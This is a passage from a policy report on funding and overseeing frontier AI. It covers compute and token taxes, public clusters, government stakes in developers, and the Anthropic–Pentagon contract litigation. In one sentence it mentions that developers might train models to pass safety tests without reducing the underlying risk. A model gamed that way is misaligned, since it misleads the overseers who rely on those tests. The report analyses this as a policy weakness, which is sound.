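On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal act does. She has not published the full text, and the outline does not specify who would decide which law is stronger. If the federal act had no audit requirement, Illinois' audits would presumably count as stronger protection. If it required looser audits than Illinois does, the question of which law is stronger could lead to years of litigation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

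## The case for taxing compute

Officials who enforce the safety laws depend on developers to report their own training compute, and legislatures have to find the money to pay those officials. Advocates of taxing compute say a tax would help with both problems. It would raise money from the AI industry for costs that the public now bears, and the state would learn from companies' tax returns who uses compute, how much and where. Most of the American proposals are for an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular good, service or activity rather than on profit.

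*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sets out the financial argument for taxing compute. Data centres can raise electricity bills for neighbours who may never use AI. In Ohio, a utility told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Employers pay payroll tax on wages, so a company that replaces a worker with software stops contributing to public retirement and health programmes for that worker, just when the worker may need help.

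Oversight costs money too, though not much so far. For 2026, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates frontier models, up to $10 million. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, expects her proposed tax on data centres' electricity to raise $1.76 billion a year. That is 176 times the Center's maximum funding. But regulators would get the money only if Congress reserved it for them, and the sponsors have proposed other uses. Salinas mentions public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste, while Senator Ron Wyden, also an Oregon Democrat, would give priority to people whom AI harms economically.

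The argument about information rests on tax authorities' existing powers to demand a company's records and compare what one company deducts with what another reports as income. If OpenAI deducts $5 billion for rented compute, its providers should together report $5 billion in income from OpenAI. A tax authority with every provider's customer list could add up what one customer rents from all of them. It could also see which Chinese companies rent chips in Virginia, where the November 2026 export rule does not apply.

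The returns would have to include customers' names and numbers of chips, which a tax on total receipts does not require. Federal law also keeps tax returns confidential, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally could not share them with export officials or AI regulators unless Congress made an exception.

### What a government could tax

Officials need to choose a tax base, which is what they measure and tax. The main options differ in how easily a company could lower its tax bill without using less compute.

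| Base | Who would pay | What an auditor would check | How a company could shrink it on paper | What officials would learn about compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Seller or importer | Factory, customs and sales records | Sell cheaply to an affiliate | Who first owned the chips |
| Data-centre receipts | Data-centre operator | Contracts and invoices | Supply its own AI business for little or nothing | What each operator earns |
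| Electricity | Data-centre operator | Utility and on-site meters | Divide a site to stay below a size limit | Where the large sites are |
| FLOP | Developer or cloud provider | Chip-hours and usage logs | Understate how hard the chips worked | How much computing each company did |
| Tokens | Company selling or running the model | Bills and server logs | Count tokens differently | How much customers use models |
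| Profit | Any profitable company | Annual accounts | Move profits to a low-tax affiliate | Almost nothing |

The United States already has a narrow tax on chips, a 25 per cent tariff on H200s that pass through the country on their way to China. A broader tax would be easy to collect because so few companies sell AI chips. But Google designs chips for its own data centres, and those have no sale price, so officials would have to tax them by total processing performance (TPP) or estimate their value. Officials would also learn nothing from a purchase tax about how buyers use the chips.

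Electricity is easier to measure over time. Salinas' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Her revenue estimate implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or an average load of about 20 gigawatts. Utilities keep their own meter readings, so operators can't easily lie about them, though a site with its own power plant would need a separate meter. The bill taxes all the electricity these data centres use, including for streaming films, so it doesn't need to define what counts as AI.

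Small differences in the tax base can change what companies do. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity used encourages operators to save power, while a tax on electricity reserved encourages them to forecast demand accurately. The second tax would address a complaint from households near data centres, who can end up paying for power lines a utility built to meet demand that never came.

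Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, while keeping its tax breaks for building them. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) argues that the combination has merit because the state still attracts investment and then charges for the costs of running the sites.

### Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts

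The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) sets out a plan by Senator Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, to tax data centres' gross receipts, meaning everything they earn before costs. The rate would be a "low single-digit" percentage, paid by the operator. The operator is whoever runs the site and sells its services, and may not be the company that owns it.

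A receipts tax is difficult to apply to a company that trains models in its own data centre, because the company does not bill itself for the computing. Wyden's staff would therefore tax the higher of the site's actual receipts and a minimum figure calculated from its costs. The minimum would include part of the cost of buildings and equipment, annual expenses such as electricity and wages, and a profit markup.

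Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and uses it only for its own models. The white paper gives no percentages, but if the rules counted a fifth of that cost each year, added $500 million of annual expenses and applied a 20 per cent markup, the minimum would be

($2 billion + $0.5 billion) × 1.2 = $3 billion.

A 3 per cent tax would then come to $90 million a year.

The white paper suggests applying this minimum to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also cover any site where a single customer takes more than half the services and spends at least $2 billion a year on data centres overall. To apply that second test, the IRS would have to know who the main customer at each site was and how much it spent elsewhere. This requirement comes closer than any other part of the plan to providing the better information that the advocates promise.

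The plan exempts companies' own small IT departments and small local operators that do not sell to hyperscalers. For all but the largest companies, it also reduces the tax in proportion to the share of a site's assets that date from before 2024. A data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 per cent less. Because the calculation uses original cost, an operator could gain by keeping nearly worthless old servers in use. The staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, but they would tax services from data centres in space.

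Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wants an energy tax in addition to the tax on receipts, with an adjustment if the operator helps lower household electricity rates. The two taxes would give officials financial records and a physical measurement to check them against.

### FLOP or tokens?

Developers commonly quote their prices per million tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on token sales. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. Countries without data centres could therefore also raise money from AI.

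Irwin and colleagues argue that a tax on FLOP would be a worse way to replace lost labour taxes than a tax on tokens. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to produce the same text with half the computation. The model would still replace as much human work, but a FLOP tax would raise half as much, while a token tax would raise the same amount. They concede that FLOP may be easier to audit, and they would consider using both taxes.

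The example works because it holds the length of the answer constant. A better model might write the website in 500 tokens, or use 5,000 because it reasons at length first. Models also divide text differently, so the same sentence can be 20 tokens for one and 30 for another. Tokens are therefore also an unstable measure of the value of work.

A FLOP tax has an advantage over a token tax for overseeing frontier development because it covers training. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in the earlier example sells no tokens during its 90-day training run, so a token tax would not charge for the run or record it. But a FLOP tax must be defined carefully because some models can run on whole-number arithmetic, which a count of FLOP leaves out. A tax on chip-hours, weighted by each chip's TPP, would avoid that loophole.

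#### Auditing a token tax

Casar, the Texas Democrat who sponsors a token tax in the House, argues that AI companies already count tokens in order to bill customers. Tax auditors have a harder job, because they can see the text that comes out of a model but not how it was produced. Irwin and colleagues describe several ways to cheat. A company could report the shortest of several valid token counts for the same text, pass off one model as another, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model produces while reasoning. They suggest three levels of audit:

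1. The cloud provider that runs the model keeps its own token logs, and the tax authority compares them with the developer's report.
2. If the count cannot be confirmed, officials charge for the average number of tokens that such a model uses. Norway has used a similar "norm" system to prevent tax evasion.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model generates its output, which requires access to the developer's trade secrets.

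The paper rates the token tax "high" for auditability in its comparison of taxes, but elsewhere describes reliable token logs and fair averages as unsolved research problems. For now, governments would have to rely on inspections. Google runs its own models on its own servers, so if cloud providers had to check developers, Google would be checking itself. A business running a downloaded model on its own chips has no provider and sends no bills, which Irwin and colleagues call a core problem for their scheme.

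Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has a simpler defence against miscounting tokens. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, AI companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever was higher. Redefining a token would therefore gain them little. For models with published weights, the company running the model would pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs. This provision would be hard to enforce, since few companies would admit that this was their purpose.

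The two proposals also differ on whom to tax. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, because taxing tools that businesses use to make other products can distort investment. This is standard tax policy, but it would exempt a company that bought AI to replace its call-centre staff, and such companies are the main reason to worry about lost payroll taxes.

### What 50 cents per million tokens would mean

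The investor Mark Cuban has also called for a token tax. Take a rate of 50 cents per million tokens and a target of $10 billion a year. The government would need to tax

$10 billion ÷ $0.50 × 1 million = 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens,

or about 55 trillion a day. These would have to be tokens that people still bought after the tax had raised the price.

A flat tax of 50 cents per million tokens would raise the price of cheap models by a much larger percentage than the price of expensive ones. A model that costs $10 per million tokens would cost $10.50, an increase of 5 per cent, while one that costs 5 cents would cost 55 cents, an increase of 1,000 per cent. The expensive model would go from costing 200 times as much as the cheap one to about 19 times as much. The tax would thus give customers a reason to switch from small, cheap models to expensive frontier models, even though the policy is meant to oversee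 frontier AI.

A percentage tax avoids this. At 5 per cent, the cheap model would cost only a quarter of a cent more per million tokens. The tax authority could also check sales figures without counting tokens. But raising $10 billion a year would require $200 billion of annual taxable sales, and tax revenue per token would fall whenever prices did.

### The American proposals and their prospects

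Congress has passed none of the federal taxes that its members have proposed. The table lists the main ideas.

| Sponsor | What they would tax or change | Stage reached by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Wyden | Data-centre receipts, with the rate undecided and higher for sites that hyperscalers use | Discussion draft |
| Ruben Gallego, Arizona Democrat | Data-centre revenue, at 10 per cent | White paper |
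| Bernie Moreno, Ohio Republican | State and local incentives for large AI data centres, at 100 per cent | Senate bill |
| Mark Warner, Virginia Democrat | Denial of fast depreciation for AI data centres | Senate bill |
| Elizabeth Warren | Data centres' energy, with the largest operators paying most | Newspaper-style opinion article |
| Andrea Salinas | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | House bill |
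| Greg Casar | Token value or AI revenue, at a rate that rises with unemployment | House bill |
| Mark Cuban | Tokens | Suggestion from outside Congress |

Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes the taxes proposed by Wyden, Gallego and Moreno, and Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections* describes Warren's. Senator Bernie Sanders instead proposes a one-off tax paid in company shares.

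Moreno's tax would cancel the benefit of local subsidies. If a county gave a data centre $50 million in tax breaks, the operator would owe the federal government $50 million. The county would have given up the revenue for nothing, so it would have little reason to make the offer.

Warner's bill would end a tax break instead of creating a new tax. Under "bonus depreciation", a company can deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year it starts using the equipment. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, a profitable company that bought $10 billion of servers could save $2.1 billion that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million a year. The company's total saving would be the same, but the government would collect its money sooner.

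The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). The bill is part of a package of Warner's proposals that would also give the government compulsory access to frontier models before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the data-centre part of the package as a tax, disclosure and enforcement regime, so Warner has at least paired the tax change with disclosure requirements.

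These bills will also lapse in January 2027, but their prospects will then improve. Wyden is due to become chairman of the Finance Committee, which writes tax law in the Senate. Voters also favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures in November, according to Akin. Akin also reports that Senators Schumer, Bennet and Warren joined Wyden in releasing the tax draft, but the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) names them as co-sponsors only of a separate bill on support for workers.

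Faivre and Cen argue that Senate rules give taxes an advantage over other kinds of AI regulation. Senators can pass tax changes with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats expect to hold 55 or 56 seats, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

Akin thinks Congress is more likely to take away tax breaks than to pass Wyden's new tax, because Republicans such as Moreno and Josh Hawley have proposed similar cuts to those breaks. Mayer Brown suggests a tax change could become part of a larger bill. Congress needs more than $100 billion for roads and other infrastructure, and it must raise the debt limit in the second half of 2027.

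Another bill could weaken the case for an electricity tax. In November the Senate voted 62 to 33 to make data centres above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. If the House agrees, households will be partly protected from those costs without a tax.

### Who would bear the cost

The company that owes a tax can often pass the cost on. If Amazon's seven-year contract with OpenAI fixes the price, Amazon would bear a receipts tax until the contract ended. If the contract allows Amazon to add new taxes to the bill, OpenAI would bear the cost or pass it on to its own customers.

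While chips are scarce, cloud companies already charge as much as customers will pay, so they would probably have to absorb much of a new tax. Over several years they could respond by building less, which would raise prices. Wyden's staff expect the largest companies to bear most of his tax, which is reasonable for existing data centres. But if prices rose later, part of the burden would shift to those companies' customers, who include hospitals, small software firms and universities.

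A receipts tax can also take a much larger share of profit than its rate. If a data centre keeps $5 of profit from every $100 of sales, a 3 per cent tax on receipts takes $3 of that profit. Gallego's 10 per cent tax would turn the profit into a loss unless the operator raised its prices. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that Wyden's tax could push total taxes above 100 per cent of profits in some parts of the country. Cato generally favours lower taxes, but the arithmetic is sound for operators with thin margins, such as the smaller neoclouds.

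Many economists would tax profits instead, so that companies could use as much AI as they found worthwhile and pay tax on the gains. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers have started choosing a tax before deciding its purpose. Leddy reports their view that a special tax on AI would slow its adoption without raising enough money to deal with the national debt, and that Congress should reform the taxation of capital generally. The Tax Foundation also prefers a tax on profits, and worries that the Warner and Wyden proposals would send investment abroad.

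Casar replies in an interview on TaxProf Blog that profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas revenue from an AI tax would grow as AI use and unemployment grew. He is right that profits are a poor measure of AI use, since a developer can train frontier models at a loss for years and owe no profit tax. But AI use is also a poor measure of job losses. A hospital may buy billions of tokens to write up its doctors' notes without dismissing anyone. If the purpose is to pay for unemployment, the economists have the better argument, because a broad tax would also reach companies that gain from AI without selling it.

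### Would a tax give control?

A tax gives the government control only if it is high enough to change what companies do. Current proposals are far below that level, as the example of the 20,000 H100s shows. Over 90 days the cluster uses 43.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $86 million to $130 million at the assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

| Tax | Charge on the training run |
|---|---|
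| Salinas: 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | At least $540,000 |
| Wyden: 3 per cent of receipts (an assumed rate) | $2.6 million to $3.9 million |
| Gallego: 10 per cent of receipts | $8.6 million to $13 million |
| 50 cents per million tokens sold | Nothing |

Gallego's tax, the heaviest of these, would cost as much as renting the cluster for another nine days. No developer that expected a competitive model would cancel the run because of that. The electricity figure leaves out cooling and networking, but even if they doubled it, the tax based on it would be only about 1 per cent of the rent.

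Officials would also learn of a training run late. American companies normally file federal excise returns every three months, so a 90-day run could be over before the IRS received any figures. An export official, by contrast, can refuse a licence before the chips leave the factory. If a developer did not pay the tax, the IRS could seize money or property, but it has no power to order changes to a model or stop its release.

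Congress could use a tax to control training by setting a very high rate on runs above a certain number of FLOP. This would amount to a cap, and developers would have a strong incentive to divide or relabel their runs to stay below it. Faivre and Cen call such thresholds "brittle". They also discuss lower taxes for companies whose models do well on safety tests, but warn that companies might train models to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk.

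A discount for passing an independent audit would be harder to game. But the audit would then provide the control, and legislators could require one without a tax, as Illinois has. Faivre and Cen's point about the simple majority gives supporters in Congress a reason to use the tax code anyway. Under the Senate's reconciliation rules, however, any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and a tax that existed mainly to make developers accept audits would be open to that challenge.

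## The case for public investment and ownership

A tax on a developer leaves it in charge of its models. Some advocates of oversight would rather have the government build a computing cluster, hold shares in a developer or become a large customer. Each role gives the government rights that a regulator would have to get from a legislature. The owner of a cluster decides who may use it and can read its logs. A shareholder can vote its shares or sell them. A customer can refuse to sign a contract until the terms suit it, without proving that the seller has broken a law. The public's influence depends on the terms of the arrangement, and governments have often accepted weak ones.

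### Public compute

University researchers can rarely afford a large cluster, so most people with the means to study how frontier models are trained work for the companies that train them. Several governments have programmes that aim to give more people those means.

| Programme | Aim | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Computing, data and models for researchers and teachers | A pilot since January 2024, using capacity from agencies and companies | US researchers and educators, by application |
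| California's CalCompute | A public cloud for safe and widely shared AI | None yet | To be decided, with the University of California as preferred host |
| EU AI factories | Help for European start-ups and researchers who train models | 19 chosen by October 2025; the JUPITER machine in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Start-ups, small firms and researchers, by application |
| EU AI gigafactories | Frontier training in Europe | Up to five planned, with about 100,000 chips each | Shared between private investors and public users |
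| UK AI Research Resource | Computing for British science and small firms | Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips; the government wants twenty times the 2025 capacity by 2030 | Researchers and small firms, by application |

American funding has fallen far short of what a federal task force recommended in January 2023, which was to spend $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years, or about $430 million a year. OpenAI's contract with Amazon alone averages $5.4 billion a year. Congress did not provide the money, so the National Science Foundation started a pilot with what agencies and companies would contribute. Nvidia pledged $30 million of support and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits, so researchers who want to check the industry's claims depend partly on its donations.

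CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, is still only a plan. SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also requires a state consortium to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work.

The European gigafactories would be much larger, though mostly private. The European Commission proposed that the EU pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment and that host countries at least match that share. Private investors could then pay up to two thirds, and they will expect a corresponding say in who uses the chips.

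For comparison, xAI's Colossus cluster started operating in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, about 18 times as many chips as Isambard-AI and four times as many as JUPITER. The chips in both public machines are roughly as fast as an H100. The training run in the earlier example, which takes 20,000 H100s 90 days, would occupy JUPITER for 75 days and Isambard-AI for about 330. JUPITER could reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. But its operators built it to serve many projects at once, and they would have to turn away all other users during that time.

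A public cluster gives the state full control, but only over that cluster. The operator can reserve time for safety research, require users to publish their results and suspend a project immediately. The British government promised priority on the national machines to its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Officials who manage large training runs also learn which records to ask a developer for and how to recognise implausible answers, although developers such as OpenAI still don't have to hand over the records.

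### Shares and vetoes

Owning part of a developer looks like a more direct way to influence it. Reuven Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* reviews the main American ideas, including a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz that the largest AI companies pay a tax in shares instead of cash. Senator Bernie Sanders based a bill on their proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made his own offer, and the Trump administration already holds stakes in companies in other industries.

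| Stake or proposal | What the public gets | Say in decisions | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, August 2025 | Nearly 10 per cent, for $8.9 billion | No board seat | Made the government Intel's largest shareholder |
| U.S. Steel, June 2025 | A "golden share", with no part of the profits | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions | In force, and used at least once |
| OpenAI's offer | 5 per cent, worth $42.6 billion | Not settled | Early talks in July 2026 |
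| Sanders' bill | 50 per cent of the largest AI companies | Votes, through a public commission | No committee hearing by July 2026 |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz's tax | Shares in large AI companies, held in a public trust | Limited governance rights | Academic proposal that Sanders adapted |

The Intel stake is large but gives the government very little say. According to Intel's announcement of the deal, the government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. A pension fund with a much smaller holding can at least vote against the management. The government did get the right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel if the company loses majority control of its chip factories, the news site SAN reports. This right is useful because it penalises Intel for selling them.

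The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government a veto without a financial interest. Washington obtained it in return for letting Nippon Steel of Japan buy the company. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or shift jobs abroad, among other things. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it dropped the plan after the commerce secretary threatened to use the veto. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto the sale of the company, the publication of its model weights or the release of a model that had failed a safety test. But the government could demand the share in U.S. Steel only because it already had the power to block the takeover.

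#### OpenAI's 5 per cent

*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Altman first raised the idea of a government stake in early 2025. Under the version the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers would each give up a 5 per cent stake, to be held by a public fund. President Trump has called public stakes in AI giants "a beautiful thing". None of the other companies had agreed by July. SAN notes that the fund would probably need an act of Congress, whereas the administration bought its Intel shares without one.

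A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March. It would carry little voting power, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors under the 2025 restructuring. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes and could outvote a shareholder with 5 per cent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California gained more influence over OpenAI without owning any of it. Because they could have opposed the restructuring, they secured a commitment that the company would keep a safety committee with the power to halt a release.

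#### Taking shares as a tax

Under Bearer-Friend and Polcz's plan, the government pays nothing for its shares. If a company has 950 million shares and owes the public 5 per cent, it issues 50 million new ones to a public trust, which then owns 50 million out of a billion. The company pays no cash, and every existing investor's portion shrinks by a twentieth. The trust would receive each class of share in proportion to what is already outstanding, so where founders hold special shares with extra votes, it would get some of those too. This also makes accounting tricks less useful. A company can report low profits to the tax authority while telling investors that business is excellent, but it can't easily give the trust worse shares than its other investors hold.

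Sanders would take half of each company once its annual AI sales reached $200 million, and would first require companies with other businesses to split those off. Avi-Yonah describes a seven-member commission, which the president would nominate from a list supplied by Congress. The resulting fund, which Sanders estimates at $7 trillion, would pay out 5 per cent of its value a year, or $350 billion. That is roughly $1,000 for every American, though part of the money would go to services such as health care.

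The fund would have trouble paying this in cash. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so it would have to sell shares, and each sale would reduce the public's votes. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, a 50 per cent stake would fall to just under 30 per cent after ten years, regardless of the share price. Avi-Yonah raises the same problem with Bearer-Friend and Polcz's tax. The fund could force the companies to pay dividends only if it had more control than an ordinary minority shareholder. The government would therefore have to give up some influence to raise revenue, unless it also kept a golden share, as Avi-Yonah recommends.

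A government can also buy shares like any other investor. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) gives inconsistent valuations of about $1.27 trillion and $1.5 trillion. A five per cent stake would have cost between $63 billion and $75 billion. The tax plans shift that expense to existing shareholders.

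### Oil fields, power companies and AI developers

Altman models the fund on Alaska's, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz also mention Norway's. Alaska's constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a permanent fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, holds direct stakes in many fields and owns about two thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. Norway's oil savings have grown into one of the world's biggest investment funds.

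Both governments could ask for so much because they controlled the resource before any company arrived. A company that finds Norway's terms too harsh can leave, but the oil stays under the sea for the next bidder. Bearer-Friend and Polcz similarly argue that AI developers built their models from data that belonged to the public. This argument has some force as a moral claim to a share of the profits, but it gives the state less leverage than an oil field does, because developers already have copies of the data and a government can't lease it to someone else instead.

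The funds are also a poor example of public control. Alaskans receive money from their fund, but it has no authority over where companies drill. The state controls drilling through leases and permits, as Norway does through its licences. Copying only the fund would give Americans a dividend from AI but no control over Altman's decisions.

Public utilities offer a closer model of control. Avi-Yonah quotes at length the historian William Novak, who describes how American reformers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries brought railways, power companies and other essential businesses under public supervision. Officials fixed prices and monitored the companies continuously, and some cities took over ownership. Avi-Yonah thinks AI may need equally strong measures. A power company accepts such measures because it can't move its wires or customers elsewhere. In return, it often gets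 a monopoly and a reasonable profit.

Unlike utilities, AI developers don't have to be near their customers. A business in Ohio can pay to use a model running in Norway, and the developer can choose where to build its next cluster, although how readily companies would leave is disputed. The utility comparison fits existing data centres better, since they are fixed in place. A state could set strict terms for those sites and still be unable to regulate the models that run on them.

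Shares have an advantage here because they apply wherever the company operates. A public stake in OpenAI would cover its profits from a cluster in Norway as well as one in Texas. However, the founders of a new company could incorporate in London to avoid handing over half of it. Congress could respond by requiring shares from any developer that sells to Americans, much as the EU regulates any provider in its market, but a foreign government might not let its companies comply.

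Advocates of "public AI" propose building AI that the public owns. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Alex Pascal and Ganesh Sitaraman call for publicly owned computing and models alongside utility-style regulation of private ones. A public laboratory would not move abroad to escape its own government, and it would give officials an alternative when a private supplier's terms were unacceptable.

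Switzerland has shown that the idea can work on a modest scale. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with open weights. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 6 per cent of the American one. A ministry could use such a model to summarise documents without asking a company's permission. But it would not replace a frontier model for work that needs one, and it would give the ministry no influence over the companies that make frontier models.

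### Shareholder and regulator

A government that owns shares in a developer gains when the developer grows, but it may also have to order that developer to stop doing something. Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the Biden administration's semiconductor subsidies, objected to the Intel deal for this reason, according to Avi-Yonah. They asked whether officials setting chip policy would act as "national stewards or as corporate shareholders".

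The proposed OpenAI stake would create a large conflict of interest. If regulators delayed a flagship model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, more than 400 times the maximum 2026 budget of the federal office that evaluates frontier models. A stake in OpenAI alone would also give the government a reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic. Equal stakes in every company would remove that bias, but the government would then profit from the whole industry's growth and lose money by slowing it.

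Avi-Yonah thinks legislation by Congress would reduce the conflict somewhat, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect conflict-of-interest rules to apply. The most obvious rule would put the shares in an independent trust that regulators could not instruct. This would keep the fund's interests from influencing regulation, but it would also stop elected officials from using the shares to influence the company, which is half the reason for owning them. The conflict would be inherent in Sanders' commission, whose members would have to promote both public safety and the fund's solvency.

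Avi-Yonah also sees a political risk. If a partly public company's model did serious harm, voters might blame the government for failing to stop it. That could make politicians more careful about safety, or give them a reason to play down an accident.

A golden share is the better instrument if the aim is control, since its holder gains nothing from a higher share price. But it concentrates power. The president holds the veto over U.S. Steel, and could use a similar veto over an AI company to punish it or favour a rival unless the law listed the permitted reasons. The government can also sometimes stop a model without holding a share. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive, Avcioglu reports, and by the end of the month it had permission to restore them.

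### The government as a customer

A government can ask for terms in its purchasing contracts that the law doesn't require. For example, it could refuse to buy any model that hasn't been independently audited, or require suppliers to report accidents within a day. The most informative test of this approach so far came from a dispute in which the buyer wanted fewer safety limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. But the company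 couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't shut down a copy on the department's systems.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a risk to the military supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

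Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then made formal designations under two statutes.

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the pressure therefore came from the ban on contractors, who wanted to keep their Pentagon business, rather than from the loss of the department's own purchases.

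#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company in unrelated work. Under her ruling, the department can still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

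A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found sufficient risk in how Anthropic trains Claude, even if the company can't alter a model after delivery. The majority also attributed the designation to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

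The evidence for the designation was thin. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California viewed apparently the same incidents very differently. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The supposed objection was an unnamed executive's remark to another supplier, and Anthropic's chief executive had told the department that he had no objection. The day after the designation, a senior defence official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

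On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar pro-executive decisions three times since 2018.

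#### What a buyer can demand

There is a good democratic argument for the department's position, because an elected government answers to voters for how it uses force and a software supplier does not. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The department could have acted on that argument by buying from another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban.

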